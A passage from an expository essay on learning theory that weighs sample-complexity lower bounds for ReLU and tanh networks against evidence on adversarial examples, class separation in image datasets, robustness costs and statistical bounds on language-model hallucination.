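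The hat fits into the correction, which shifts the first coordinate of x by the hat's height at x and leaves the other coordinates alone, so the block changes nothing outside one small cube. Li and colleagues use a hat that falls to zero at a distance of 1/M from its peak, and they set the peak's height to 1/(6dM) to keep the slope at 1/2 or less. Even a learner that knows the rest of the network cannot tell where the hat is.

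The proof needs an extra step for convolutional blocks, because a block with one input channel and one output channel must treat all cyclic shifts of its input alike. If it has a hat at one point, it also has a copy at each of the other d − 1 shifted positions. One sample can then rule out d hats, so the proof cuts the cube into d times as many cells. In both cases, the error in the L^p norm is at least C·m^(−1/d − 1/p), where the constant C does not depend on m.

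However, C shrinks exponentially as d grows. With ten inputs, a million samples and the identity map as the known part of the network, the published constant for ordinary residual blocks gives a uniform error of only 0.00000008. This figure is so small mostly because the proof guarantees only that one cell in 3,072 is free of samples, when at least a third of them must be. With the better count, the same argument gives about 0.0003, which is still small because a correction with a slope below 1 cannot form a tall, narrow peak. Invertibility leaves the exponent unchanged, but for a single unknown block, most applications would tolerate the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable.

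### Tanh networks and rounding

In *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) replace ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Tanh is common in recurrent networks and networks that solve physical equations.

Tanh networks cannot produce exact hats because tanh is *analytic*, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point. Any network built from tanh is analytic too, and an analytic function that is zero throughout even a tiny region is zero everywhere. A tanh network with a peak must therefore differ slightly from zero at almost every other input. A learner given exact values could tell it from the zero function with almost any single sample.

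But computers round. Grohs and Trödler assume that the learner sees any value no larger than some threshold as zero, so a network only has to fall below the threshold outside a small cube. They build one as follows:

1. The first layer has two tanh neurons for each input. The difference between the two is a smooth bump in that coordinate, centred wherever we like.
2. The second layer averages the bumps and subtracts a constant, so that the result is positive near the chosen point and negative outside a small cube around it, though perhaps only just.
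3. The middle layers apply tanh(ax) over and over, with a greater than 1. With a = 2, the value 0.01 becomes 0.02, then 0.04, and eventually settles near 0.96, where tanh(2x) equals x. The value −0.01 settles near −0.96. A slight difference in sign thus grows into a jump between two fixed levels.
4. The last layer adds a constant that cancels the lower level, which leaves a peak inside the cube and almost nothing outside.

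Their example has 15 inputs, 12 layers, 45 neurons per layer, weights up to 2 and a threshold of 10⁻⁶⁹. With up to 10⁷¹ samples, no method can guarantee a uniform error below 0.49. Beyond that limit, the theorem no longer applies. Unlike the ReLU bound, this one does not shrink as the number of samples grows toward the limit, because tanh levels off at the same height however narrow the peak is. The objection about scale is also weaker here than for ReLU networks with outputs in the trillions, since no network in this class can output more than 92.

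The threshold of 10⁻⁶⁹ doesn't match any standard number format. Double precision, the usual format in scientific computing, can represent positive numbers down to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so it would not round 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero. Single precision would, since its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Grohs and Trödler report that the sample limit falls to 10¹³ for a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁶, which is much closer to the smallest number in double precision. Under the theorem's conditions, eight of the nine middle layers must then push the remainder below the threshold, leaving one to narrow the peak. At 10⁻⁶⁹, four layers reduce the remainder and five narrow the peak.

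They also point out that the threshold has to be tiny only because the hat function's baseline is zero. If the baseline were a constant near 1, double precision could not represent differences much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, so rounding would hide the remainder far more easily. Measurements of real quantities are even less precise. Rounding is therefore a fairly safe assumption, despite the unusual number in the example.

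The example is further from real data. To miss all 10⁷¹ samples, the hats must fit into cubes about 1/59,000 of a unit wide, while neighbouring values of an 8-bit pixel are 1/255 apart. As in the ReLU example, the samples would also far outnumber the possible inputs. With a million samples, the cubes can be a third of a unit wide, which is much wider than the gap between pixel values. But the region where the proof guarantees a high value is still only about 0.035 wide in each of the 15 coordinates. A random input has about a 10⁻²² chance of falling in it, so ordinary testing would not find it.

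Grohs and Trödler also conclude that an accurate learning method would have to be unstable. Two networks in the class can agree to within 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at every sample and still differ by about 0.5 somewhere, so the output of a method that recovered both accurately would have to change greatly in response to minute changes in its training data. This is an instability of the learning method, whereas adversarial examples concern a network that has already been trained.

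None of these theorems covers a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Grohs and Trödler mention the language models BERT and GPT, which use a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, but only as motivation. Like tanh, GELU is analytic, so it rules out exact hats. The construction with repeated tanh layers doesn't carry over directly to GELU, because it relies on a function that levels off at both ends, and GELU keeps growing for large positive inputs. Li and colleagues note that transformers contain residual connections, but the blocks in their theorem have no attention, which transformers use to relate the parts of their input to one another.

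### Classes that few samples determine

Some function classes avoid this difficulty. A polynomial of degree at most n in one variable has n + 1 coefficients, and n + 1 exact samples determine it at every input. It can't have an undetected peak between the samples, because a polynomial of degree at most n that is zero at n + 1 points is zero everywhere.

Rounding errors matter here too, but we can control them by choosing the points well. For polynomials of degree 20, evenly spaced points can magnify rounding errors about 11,000 times. Chebyshev points, which crowd together towards the ends of the interval, magnify them only about three times. Grohs and Trödler contrast this with tanh networks, for which no choice of points helps within the sample limit.

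Grohs and Voigtlaender compare networks with smooth functions of several variables. Suppose polynomials of degree n approximate a class of functions of ten variables to within about n⁻⁴⁰. These polynomials have on the order of n¹⁰ coefficients, so the error shrinks like the number of coefficients to the power −4. By a classical result, the uniform error shrinks at essentially the same rate in the number of samples. The network class in the earlier example also had a rate of 4 in the number of weights, but its rate in the number of samples was 1/15.

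A problem without a gap can still be infeasible. The rate for these smooth functions is generally the exponent of n divided by the dimension. With n⁻² and 100 variables, the rate is 0.02, so halving the error takes 2⁵⁰ times as many samples. Polynomials in many variables are feasible when they have few terms. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has at most 5,151 coefficients, so 5,151 suitable samples determine it. If we sample at points where at most two variables are nonzero, errors in the samples grow by a factor of at most about 21,000, so double precision still gives an accurate answer.

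Even fewer samples, 2s, are enough if the polynomial has at most s terms, whatever their degree and even if we don't know which terms they are. We set the variables to 1/2^k, 1/3^k, 1/5^k and so on through the primes, for k from 0 to 2s − 1. Each term then equals its coefficient divided by N^k, where N is a whole number. Different terms have different N, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. The difference between two such polynomials has at most 2s terms, and it can be zero for all 2s values of k only if all its coefficients are zero. Ten exact samples therefore determine any polynomial with five terms, in any number of variables. The method needs exact values because most terms soon become too small for a computer to register as k grows.

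Kernel methods offer another route. They build functions from copies of a fixed function K, centred at different points, and measure a function's size by a norm ‖f‖ that satisfies

$$|f(x)| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{K(x,x)}$$

at every input x. A function with a small norm is therefore small everywhere, so a tall peak always has a price. Grohs and colleagues list certain kernel methods, along with polynomials and trigonometric polynomials, among those whose error shrinks as fast in the number of samples as in the number of parameters. How many samples a given accuracy takes depends on the kernel: if a tall, narrow peak costs little norm, the learner has to search for it just as it would with a network.

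## Whether adversarial examples are the errors the proof describes

The second premise is that adversarial examples are failures of uniform accuracy, and of the kind the proof describes. The first part is true almost by definition. If a network calls a slightly altered photograph of a duck a "horse", its output is badly wrong at that input, and even a tiny region of such errors makes the uniform error large. The slides for *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* show this example beside a recording of "How are you?" that becomes "Open the door" after a small change. They list both as instabilities of deep learning, along with the badly fitted curve from the opening example.

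It is harder to say whether adversarial examples are also the kind of error the proof describes. In the proof, the target function has a narrow peak between the samples, and the learner misses it.

### Random teachers and the peaks their students miss

Berner and colleagues ran experiments to see whether such misses happen in practice. They trained one network, the *student*, on samples of the output of another network with random weights, the *teacher*. The experimenters could therefore compute the correct output for any input, which isn't possible with photographs. They used 40 random teachers, inputs of one and three dimensions, and between 100 and 100,000 samples, for a total of 8,640 training runs. For each number of samples, they reported the lowest worst-case error across teachers that any training setup achieved, a practical counterpart of the optimal error in the theory.

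The uniform error stayed clearly above the average error, and Berner and colleagues traced the large errors to spikes in the teacher between the samples. Nobody had designed these teachers to be difficult, so missed peaks also occur outside the proof, at least when the target is a network with random weights. The experiment covers only input dimensions one and three, so we can learn little from it about how the number of samples needed grows with the dimension. It also contains no adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the sharp changes are in the target.

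### Smooth targets that networks fit badly

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained ReLU networks on a range of known functions, many of them very smooth, with no spikes. For most functions they drew up to about 1,000 random samples, and they repeated each test 20 times with new samples. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which approximates the target by looking for a sum of polynomials that has few large terms and matches the samples.

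On extremely smooth functions, the networks typically could not get beyond four correct digits, while the polynomial method reliably reached six or seven. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable network with a suitable training procedure can match the polynomial method on such functions with the same number of samples. The samples therefore contained enough information, and standard training failed to use it. (On functions with jumps the polynomial method did poorly, and the networks at least reached some accuracy.)

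These figures are for average error. Adcock and Dexter chose the root-mean-square error over the uniform error to use one measure for both smooth and nonsmooth functions. But they report that some networks met the strict tolerance on the training points and were still numerically unstable. This could happen even when the weights were fairly small. In a network of 20 hidden layers with 800 neurons each, the weights stayed below 2 on average.

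One of their test functions is log(sin(10x) + 2) + sin(x), and the wavy target in the opening example is the same function with 5x in place of x. Since we know the formula, we can check whether 1,000 samples were too few. If we spread 1,000 points at random over an interval of length 1, the widest gap h between neighbours is typically about 0.0075. Suppose we simply join neighbouring samples with straight lines. The error between them is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative of the target, which is at most 2,525:

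$$\frac{0.0075^2}{8}\times 2525 \approx 0.018$$

The trained network was wrong by 0.19 at its worst input, about ten times as much. Drawing straight lines between the sample points would have been more accurate, so the error in the paper's illustration came from the training, not from a shortage of samples.

### Which function has the spike

The main objection to the second premise is that missing a spike in the target is a different error from producing a spike the target doesn't have. Around an adversarial example, the correct label is constant and the trained network's output changes sharply. In the proof, the target changes sharply and the learner's answer may be constant.

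Three targets in the proof give the same data: the zero function, the hat of height a and the pit of depth a. The table gives the uniform error of two possible answers.

| Learner's answer | Target is zero | Target has the hat | Target has the pit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | a | a | a |
| The hat | a | 0 | 2a | 2a |

The proof shows that no answer has a worst-case error below a. The flat answer achieves this minimum and has no error when the target is flat. An adversarial example corresponds to answering with the hat when the target is flat. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner will do this, and a learner that minimizes its worst-case error would avoid it. A method that always stayed flat where its data are flat would be consistent with the theorem. It would miss every hat but add no spikes to a smooth target.

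If changing every pixel by 0.01 really turned a photograph of a duck into a photograph of a horse, a network that still answered "duck" would make the kind of error the proof describes, but people would not call that error an adversarial example.

The two errors also differ in how hard they are to find. We have to query the target to find a peak in it, which takes many samples, but we can find a peak in a trained network by examining the network itself. The gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues does this with one calculation and no new labels, assuming that a small change to the input leaves the old label correct.

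The argument so far rests on the form of the proof and has no experimental support, and a defender of the premise has a good reply. Where the data do not determine the function, a learner has to guess. It may miss a peak that exists or add one that doesn't, and one more sample in the right place would expose either mistake.

Enough samples would indeed remove both errors. But the reply needs a further premise about training, because the flat answer fits the same data, and the theorem gives no reason why training should prefer the steep one. The reply also overlooks something the learner can know without more samples. If small changes never alter the label, each training image settles the right answer throughout a small neighbourhood. Goodfellow and colleagues made use of this when they trained a maxout network on altered digits as well as the originals, with the labels unchanged. The error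 rate on digits altered with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the labelled images were still the 60,000 of MNIST. Training on random changes of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. (These figures come from their one-step attack, so they are lower bounds.)

### Pockets or broad regions

The defender's reply also suggests that if networks fill in undetermined values by accident, adversarial examples should be small, scattered errors that differ from one network to the next, much like the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

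But the errors that Goodfellow and colleagues traced along the gradient-sign direction came in long unbroken stretches, and the network's scores for the ten digits followed a few straight-line segments. They also gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. The hat in the ten-dimensional example exceeded half its height at about one input in a billion, whereas this network was wrong at nearly every random input.

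Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many dimensions the regions of error have. For each MNIST digit, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular changes that each fool the network. Each change could be up to 5 units long, measured as straight-line distance over all 784 pixels. A change of that length, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.18.

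Tramèr and colleagues treat the training loss as linear near the digit, so the effect of a change of a given size is proportional to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. Suppose a change succeeds if this cosine is at least α. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular changes can succeed. They prove that this many exist, rounded down and limited to the number of pixels. For example, if a fifth of the effect of a change along the gradient is enough, there are 25.

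A fully connected network had 44.28 such directions on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. An average of 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions, again with length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the successful changes fill a connected region. The regions were smaller for convolutional networks, with 15.18 directions on average, of which only 2.24 also fooled another network.

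A region can be broad in this sense even if random noise almost never reaches it. To have 44 successful directions, α must be about 0.15. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/28, or 0.036. By the same linear estimate, it reaches 0.15 for roughly one random direction in 80,000. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore right that random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples, but this doesn't mean that the examples lie in pockets. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) names high dimension and local linearity as two common and compatible explanations, and the calculation here depends on both.

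### The same change for every image

If the errors were isolated, a change that fools a network on one image should not fool it on another. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that fools a network on nearly all images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current change does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds a small change that moves the image across its class boundary, then shrinks the total change if it is too large.

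They tested the result on 50,000 ImageNet images. In the best cases, a single nearly invisible change altered the network's label for more than 90% of the images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports a typical rate of about 80% for popular networks, with changes about 4% as large as the image. It also reports that changes computed for one network work well on others, and that a change computed from only 2,000 images fools a network on about half of all images.

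Adding the same change to 50,000 images produces 50,000 different points. Isolated hats could explain the failures only if there were a separate hat at the same offset from most of the images. The failures are much easier to explain if there is a direction in which the network is too sensitive everywhere.

The theorem's bound is exponential only because the hats are so narrow, so the shape of the errors also affects the sample count. Broad errors can also come from values that the data leave undetermined. Suppose that one corner pixel is black in every training image. No number of such images determines what weight a linear classifier should give the pixel, and a bad weight distorts the output whenever the pixel is not black. But the learner in the theorem may choose its inputs, and one extra sample with the pixel lit would determine the weight. Ordinary training data can therefore lack variety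 even when the problem doesn't require exponentially many samples.

### How much depends on the training data

Different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits against a maxout network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Averaging the outputs of several networks would largely cancel out independent errors, but averaging twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, barely helped. Adversarial digits built against the whole group still fooled it 91.1% of the time, and those built against one member fooled the group 87.9% of the time.

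Tramèr and colleagues found a similar closeness between networks when they measured how far an image of a digit has to move before a network's answer changes. In the adversarial direction, this distance averaged 1.64 for the first network, and the distance for a second network differed by only 0.32 on average. They also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not carry over between linear and quadratic classifiers, so shared failures are common but not inevitable.

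The strongest evidence that the training sample matters comes from an experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one network on the second. After they enlarged the adversarial changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, between 96% and 98% of the examples made for one network fooled the other network trained on the same half, but only 22% to 50% fooled a network trained on the other half. Many of the failures therefore depend on which images the network learned from, as one would expect if a shortage of data contributed to them. A substantial part does not depend on this, and the experiment does not show how many more images would remove the failures that do.

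More recent work suggests that pockets do exist, but mostly for very small changes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained five networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each from a different random start. They attacked one network and measured how much each altered image moved the average output of the other four. A score of 1 means the average output moved as much as it would between ordinary photographs of the two classes, and a score near 0 means it hardly moved. The paper calls examples with scores near 0 *adversarial bugs*, because they exploit a flaw of one particular network.

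When no pixel could change by more than 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did. The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built examples designed not to affect the other networks, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. About 86% of these examples went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

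These bugs most closely resemble the accidental peaks in the defender's reply. All five networks learned from the same photographs, so the data must have allowed different answers. But Crawford and colleagues removed most of the bugs without adding data, by using sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights that can change slightly with little loss of performance. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%.

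The method did not reduce the weaknesses that the networks share. The smallest change that exploited them still altered pixels by at most 0.013 on average, the same as with standard training, whereas adversarial training raised the figure to 0.051. Crawford and colleagues attribute the shared weaknesses to patterns that predict the labels but that people don't notice. If they are right, the network has learned something from its data that a flat answer would leave out.

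## Whether real tasks resemble the worst case

The third premise is that real tasks are as hard as the worst members of the target class. The 2022 theorem doesn't establish this. It proves that every algorithm with too few samples fails on some target, but that target can differ between algorithms. No single target makes every algorithm fail, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs a function u is exactly right when the target is u, though it is useless for any other target. Whether training fails on photographs therefore depends on both the training method and the rule that connects photographs to labels, and the theorem makes no assumption about either.

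### What the theorem leaves open

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* leaves to future work, in its closing section, whether failure is *generic*, meaning that it happens on most targets. It suggests one approach, which is to prove that the class contains hard functions built from many different targets. Adding a hat that lies between the samples to a target u, or subtracting it, leaves the data the same, so a learner must be wrong about at least one of the two altered functions. If this works for many u, then hard functions are spread throughout the class. They could still be rare in practice, because a learner may be right about u and wrong only about altered versions that never occur.

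The typical error depends on how the targets are chosen. If the target has a hat at a random position, equally likely to point up or down, a learner with too few samples is wrong by at least half the hat's height on average. The argument against randomized learners proves this. If the targets are networks with random weights, the errors in the student-teacher experiments are less severe. With 100 samples of a function of one variable, the best student's largest error on the hardest of the 40 teachers was 0.0027, about 11 times its average error. Smooth targets may not contain a hat that the samples could miss.

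Berner and colleagues also accept that knowledge about the target may remove the barrier. If we know that a polynomial approximates the target well, we can fit the polynomial from a manageable number of samples and then write it as a network. They point out that this method is very different from ordinary deep learning, because it fixes most of the network's weights in advance.

They defend their choice of target class by arguing that someone who represents an unknown function by a network, and knows nothing else about it, should at least want the method to work when the function really is a network. This is reasonable, and sometimes the target is a network, as when an attacker tries to copy a company's model by querying it. But the requirement covers every network of the given size, including those with slopes in the billions. People who train image classifiers can't write down the true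 rule, but they do know that a tiny change to each pixel doesn't change the correct label.

### How far apart differently labelled images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image collections for the closest images with different labels. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

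| Collection | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Usual size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The closest training pair is three times as far apart as the usual attack for SVHN, about seven times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. (Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In SVHN these were three out of 73,257.)

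A robust classifier exists whenever this distance is more than twice the size of the attack. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, measured to that class's closest member. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 training image by 0.031, the image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other, so its label stays the same.

The classifier is also smooth. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes, and for two classes let

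$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class B}) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class A})}{2r}$$

f is at least 1 on class A and at most −1 on class B, so its sign gives the label. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 and 1/r is about 9.4. The labels in these datasets can therefore be fit by functions far less steep than the hats behind the figure of 10¹⁶⁰ samples, which had slopes of about 6 billion.

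This is good evidence that the true rule for images is not one of the steep functions in the proof, but it doesn't show that few samples are enough to learn the rule. Krieg and Ullrich prove a lower bound for Lipschitz functions, which implies that a learner would need about 10²²⁰ samples to learn every function with Lipschitz constant 9.4 on 3,072 inputs (the number in a CIFAR-10 image) closely enough to get its sign right. A smooth target is therefore not enough to make a guarantee over the whole input space practical. The learner would have to exploit the fact that natural images occupy very little of that space.

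Separation is also a weaker condition than it may seem. Two CIFAR-10 images count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 0.212, as could easily happen with two photographs of the same dog. Even when classes are separated, a new image may lie closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any from its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), which confirms that image collections are separated, calls this a misalignment problem. Yang and colleagues note that they measured finite collections, not the full range of images people might take, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

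*OCCAM* (2024) found that images from different classes of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are also typically well separated. But *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied the same test to 13 other datasets and found that five contained examples with nearly identical features and different labels. In the two worst datasets, only 68% and 79% of the examples passed.

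Yang and colleagues also measured how steep trained networks are near the test images, by searching for the input change that moves the outputs most relative to its size. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave a steepness of 426, and the network classified 93.81% of the test images correctly but none of them under attack. With TRADES, a training method that penalizes changes in output near each training image, the steepness fell to 13 and accuracy under attack rose to 48.58%, although ordinary accuracy fell to 84.46%. Both networks were trained on the same images and labels, so most of the steepness came from the training method. A shortage of data may also contribute to the instability, because the TRADES network's accuracy under attack was about 43 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images, and such a gap often narrows with more examples.

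### An earlier bound that overestimated the difficulty

A correct lower bound can give the wrong impression of a real task. For example, we can derive such a bound for average error on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images.

A ReLU network with about 300,000 parameters can assign any labels to any 100,000 different images. Its first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights chosen so that every image gets a different number. The next layer uses about 100,000 neurons to fit a piecewise linear function through the desired labels, with a change of slope at each image. Suppose we choose each label uniformly at random from ten classes and show a learner 50,000 labelled examples from this set. At least half the images remain unseen, and the learner's guesses for those will be wrong 90% of the time on average, whatever method it uses. Its expected error over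 the whole set is therefore at least 45%. This is an average over all labellings, so the error must be at least that high for some labelling, and therefore for some network in the class.

The standard network that Yang and colleagues trained fitted every training image and misclassified 6.19% of the test images. It did well because the real labels follow patterns. This doesn't contradict the bound, which covers all possible labellings, including those without patterns.

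Upper bounds gave no better indication. Berner and colleagues cite the standard result that a class with capacity D can be learned to an average squared error of ε from on the order of D/ε² samples. The capacity here is the *pseudodimension*, which extends to numerical outputs the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. For the class just described, D is at least 100,000, so the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only with roughly ten million samples. Training succeeds with 50,000 images, even though the theory gives no guarantee for that number.

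Neither a large upper bound nor a large lower bound on sample complexity is enough to predict what will happen on a particular task. If we have fewer samples than the upper bound, we lose the guarantee of success, but we have no reason to expect failure, because a better analysis might show that far fewer samples are enough. A lower bound proves that learning with fewer samples fails on some task in the class, but the task at hand may be an easier one.

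Theory has done better at predicting how quickly average error falls. In *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2025) report that theory and experiments both suggest a rate of 1/√n for n samples, where traditional statistics might suggest 1/n. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data. The rate describes the trend but not how large the error is to begin with.

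### A lower bound that depends on the data

Lower bounds can be more informative when they depend on something we can measure in the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived one for language models, which sometimes produce plausible but false statements called hallucinations. (Berner and Grohs use the same word for false details in reconstructed images.)

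The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, which we can't work out from other facts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next such fact will be new to a model is the share of the n facts in its training text that appear only once. This works because a fact removed at random from those n is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once.

Suppose the share is 20%, and suppose the model is *calibrated*, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. It must then put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. Among those, it cannot tell true from false, and every true birthday has 364 false alternatives. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. In the version that holds with a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

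$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. These assumptions mostly simplify the mathematics or make the model's task easier. The argument depends much more on *regularity*, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit and correctly guess a lunch that wasn't in the training text.

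*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know", and proved a nearly matching upper bound. With a billion training examples about birthdays, 20% of them seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least 18.9% of the time, and some efficient algorithm keeps the rate to about 20.0%. The facts are random rather than chosen to defeat the learner, so the result describes nearly every case of this sort, not only the worst.

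Their account also explains why a model guesses, whereas the theorem on ReLU networks doesn't explain why spikes occur. The first stage of training rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model puts too much or too little total probability on the statements it treats as likely, rescaling those probabilities improves its score, so training pushes it towards calibration. Calibration then forces it to guess, whereas a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates but isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for *base models*, which have been through only that first stage. They think it persists after later training largely because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

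Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied how many appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction is as predicted, but the size depends heavily on miscalibration, which has to account for the other half when every fact appears once. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied so much between models that they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which shifted probability towards facts the models had seen. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%. (The paper's two listed reviewers have the initials and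 affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not a wholly independent check.)

Models are notorious for inventing book titles and journal articles, but the bound doesn't explain this, because real ones usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this limit and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework has no real notion of truth, because it counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce. They also show that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often they occur, the original bound weakens as the training text grows. With one fact per thousand possible statements, it guarantees nothing after about a thousand documents. Their own bound avoids this problem by measuring how much probability a model gives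 to statements outside its training data. In their analysis, a model that says new things will very probably hallucinate even if it isn't calibrated.

### When a bound explains a failure

A bound can explain a failure only if it applies to the real target, predicts roughly how large the failure will be, and predicts what would reduce it. The hallucination bound does fairly well by this standard. It applies to facts without a pattern, which excludes arithmetic. It gives a hallucination rate, though one that depends on miscalibration. It also implies that the rate should fall when facts appear more often or when the model is less calibrated, and Miao and Kearns observed both effects.

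The theorem on ReLU networks is a much worse explanation of adversarial examples. To apply it to photographs, we would need to know that the true rule for labelling them may contain narrow peaks, and the distances between classes suggest that it need not. The size of the predicted error also depends on the weights of a network that computes the true rule, and nobody knows those weights. The bound on the largest error shrinks like m^(−1/d), so for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, doubling the data lowers it by less than 0.1%. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues prevented most of the errors under attack by training on altered digits, without collecting any new labelled images. Standard training therefore failed on those digits largely because it didn't use the knowledge that small changes leave the label the same, and the theorem doesn't establish how many samples a learner needs once it uses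 that knowledge.

A shortage of samples can explain instability in simpler settings. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse inputs with one informative coordinate and d coordinates of noise. The true rule only rescales the informative coordinate. A linear predictor built from n training inputs also picks up some of their noise. If the informative coordinate has variance γ and each noise coordinate has variance 1, the predictor's weights on the noise coordinates form a vector of length √(d/(γ²n)) when its weight on the informative coordinate is correct.

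With d = 50,000, γ = 100 and n = 500, this length is 0.1. The average squared error on random inputs is 0.01, compared with a label variance of 1. But an adversary can align a change to the input with the unwanted part. A change about 4% as long as a typical input then moves the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the labels. A random change of the same length typically moves it by less than 0.005. The target is a linear function with no hidden peaks, and the instability comes from noise that the learner fitted as if it were signal. Four times as many samples would halve the adversary's effect.

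## The extra samples that robustness costs in specific data models

The 2022 theorem concerns uniform error, but a reliable image classifier needs only a small robust error, because its answers on meaningless inputs don't matter. The relevant question is therefore how many more samples are needed for a small robust error than for ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, answered the question of how many extra samples robustness requires for two simple kinds of data. They specified exactly how the inputs are generated, so they could calculate how well a learner does on them without considering the worst-case target in a large class.

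### Two clouds of points

In their *Gaussian model*, an input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A fixed list θ, which the learner doesn't know, is the centre of the +1 class, and −θ is the centre of the other. Each input is the centre of its class plus noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here g is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. An adversary may change each coordinate of an input by up to ε.

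If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one labelled sample is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the sample x by its label y to get the weights w = yx. It then labels a new input +1 if the weighted sum of the input's coordinates is positive, and −1 otherwise.

Robust accuracy takes more. When σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, the same method applied to the average of n samples has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

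$$n \ge 64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

This holds for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and for smaller ε one sample is still enough. For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution. They prove that every learning method, linear or not, then has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}$$

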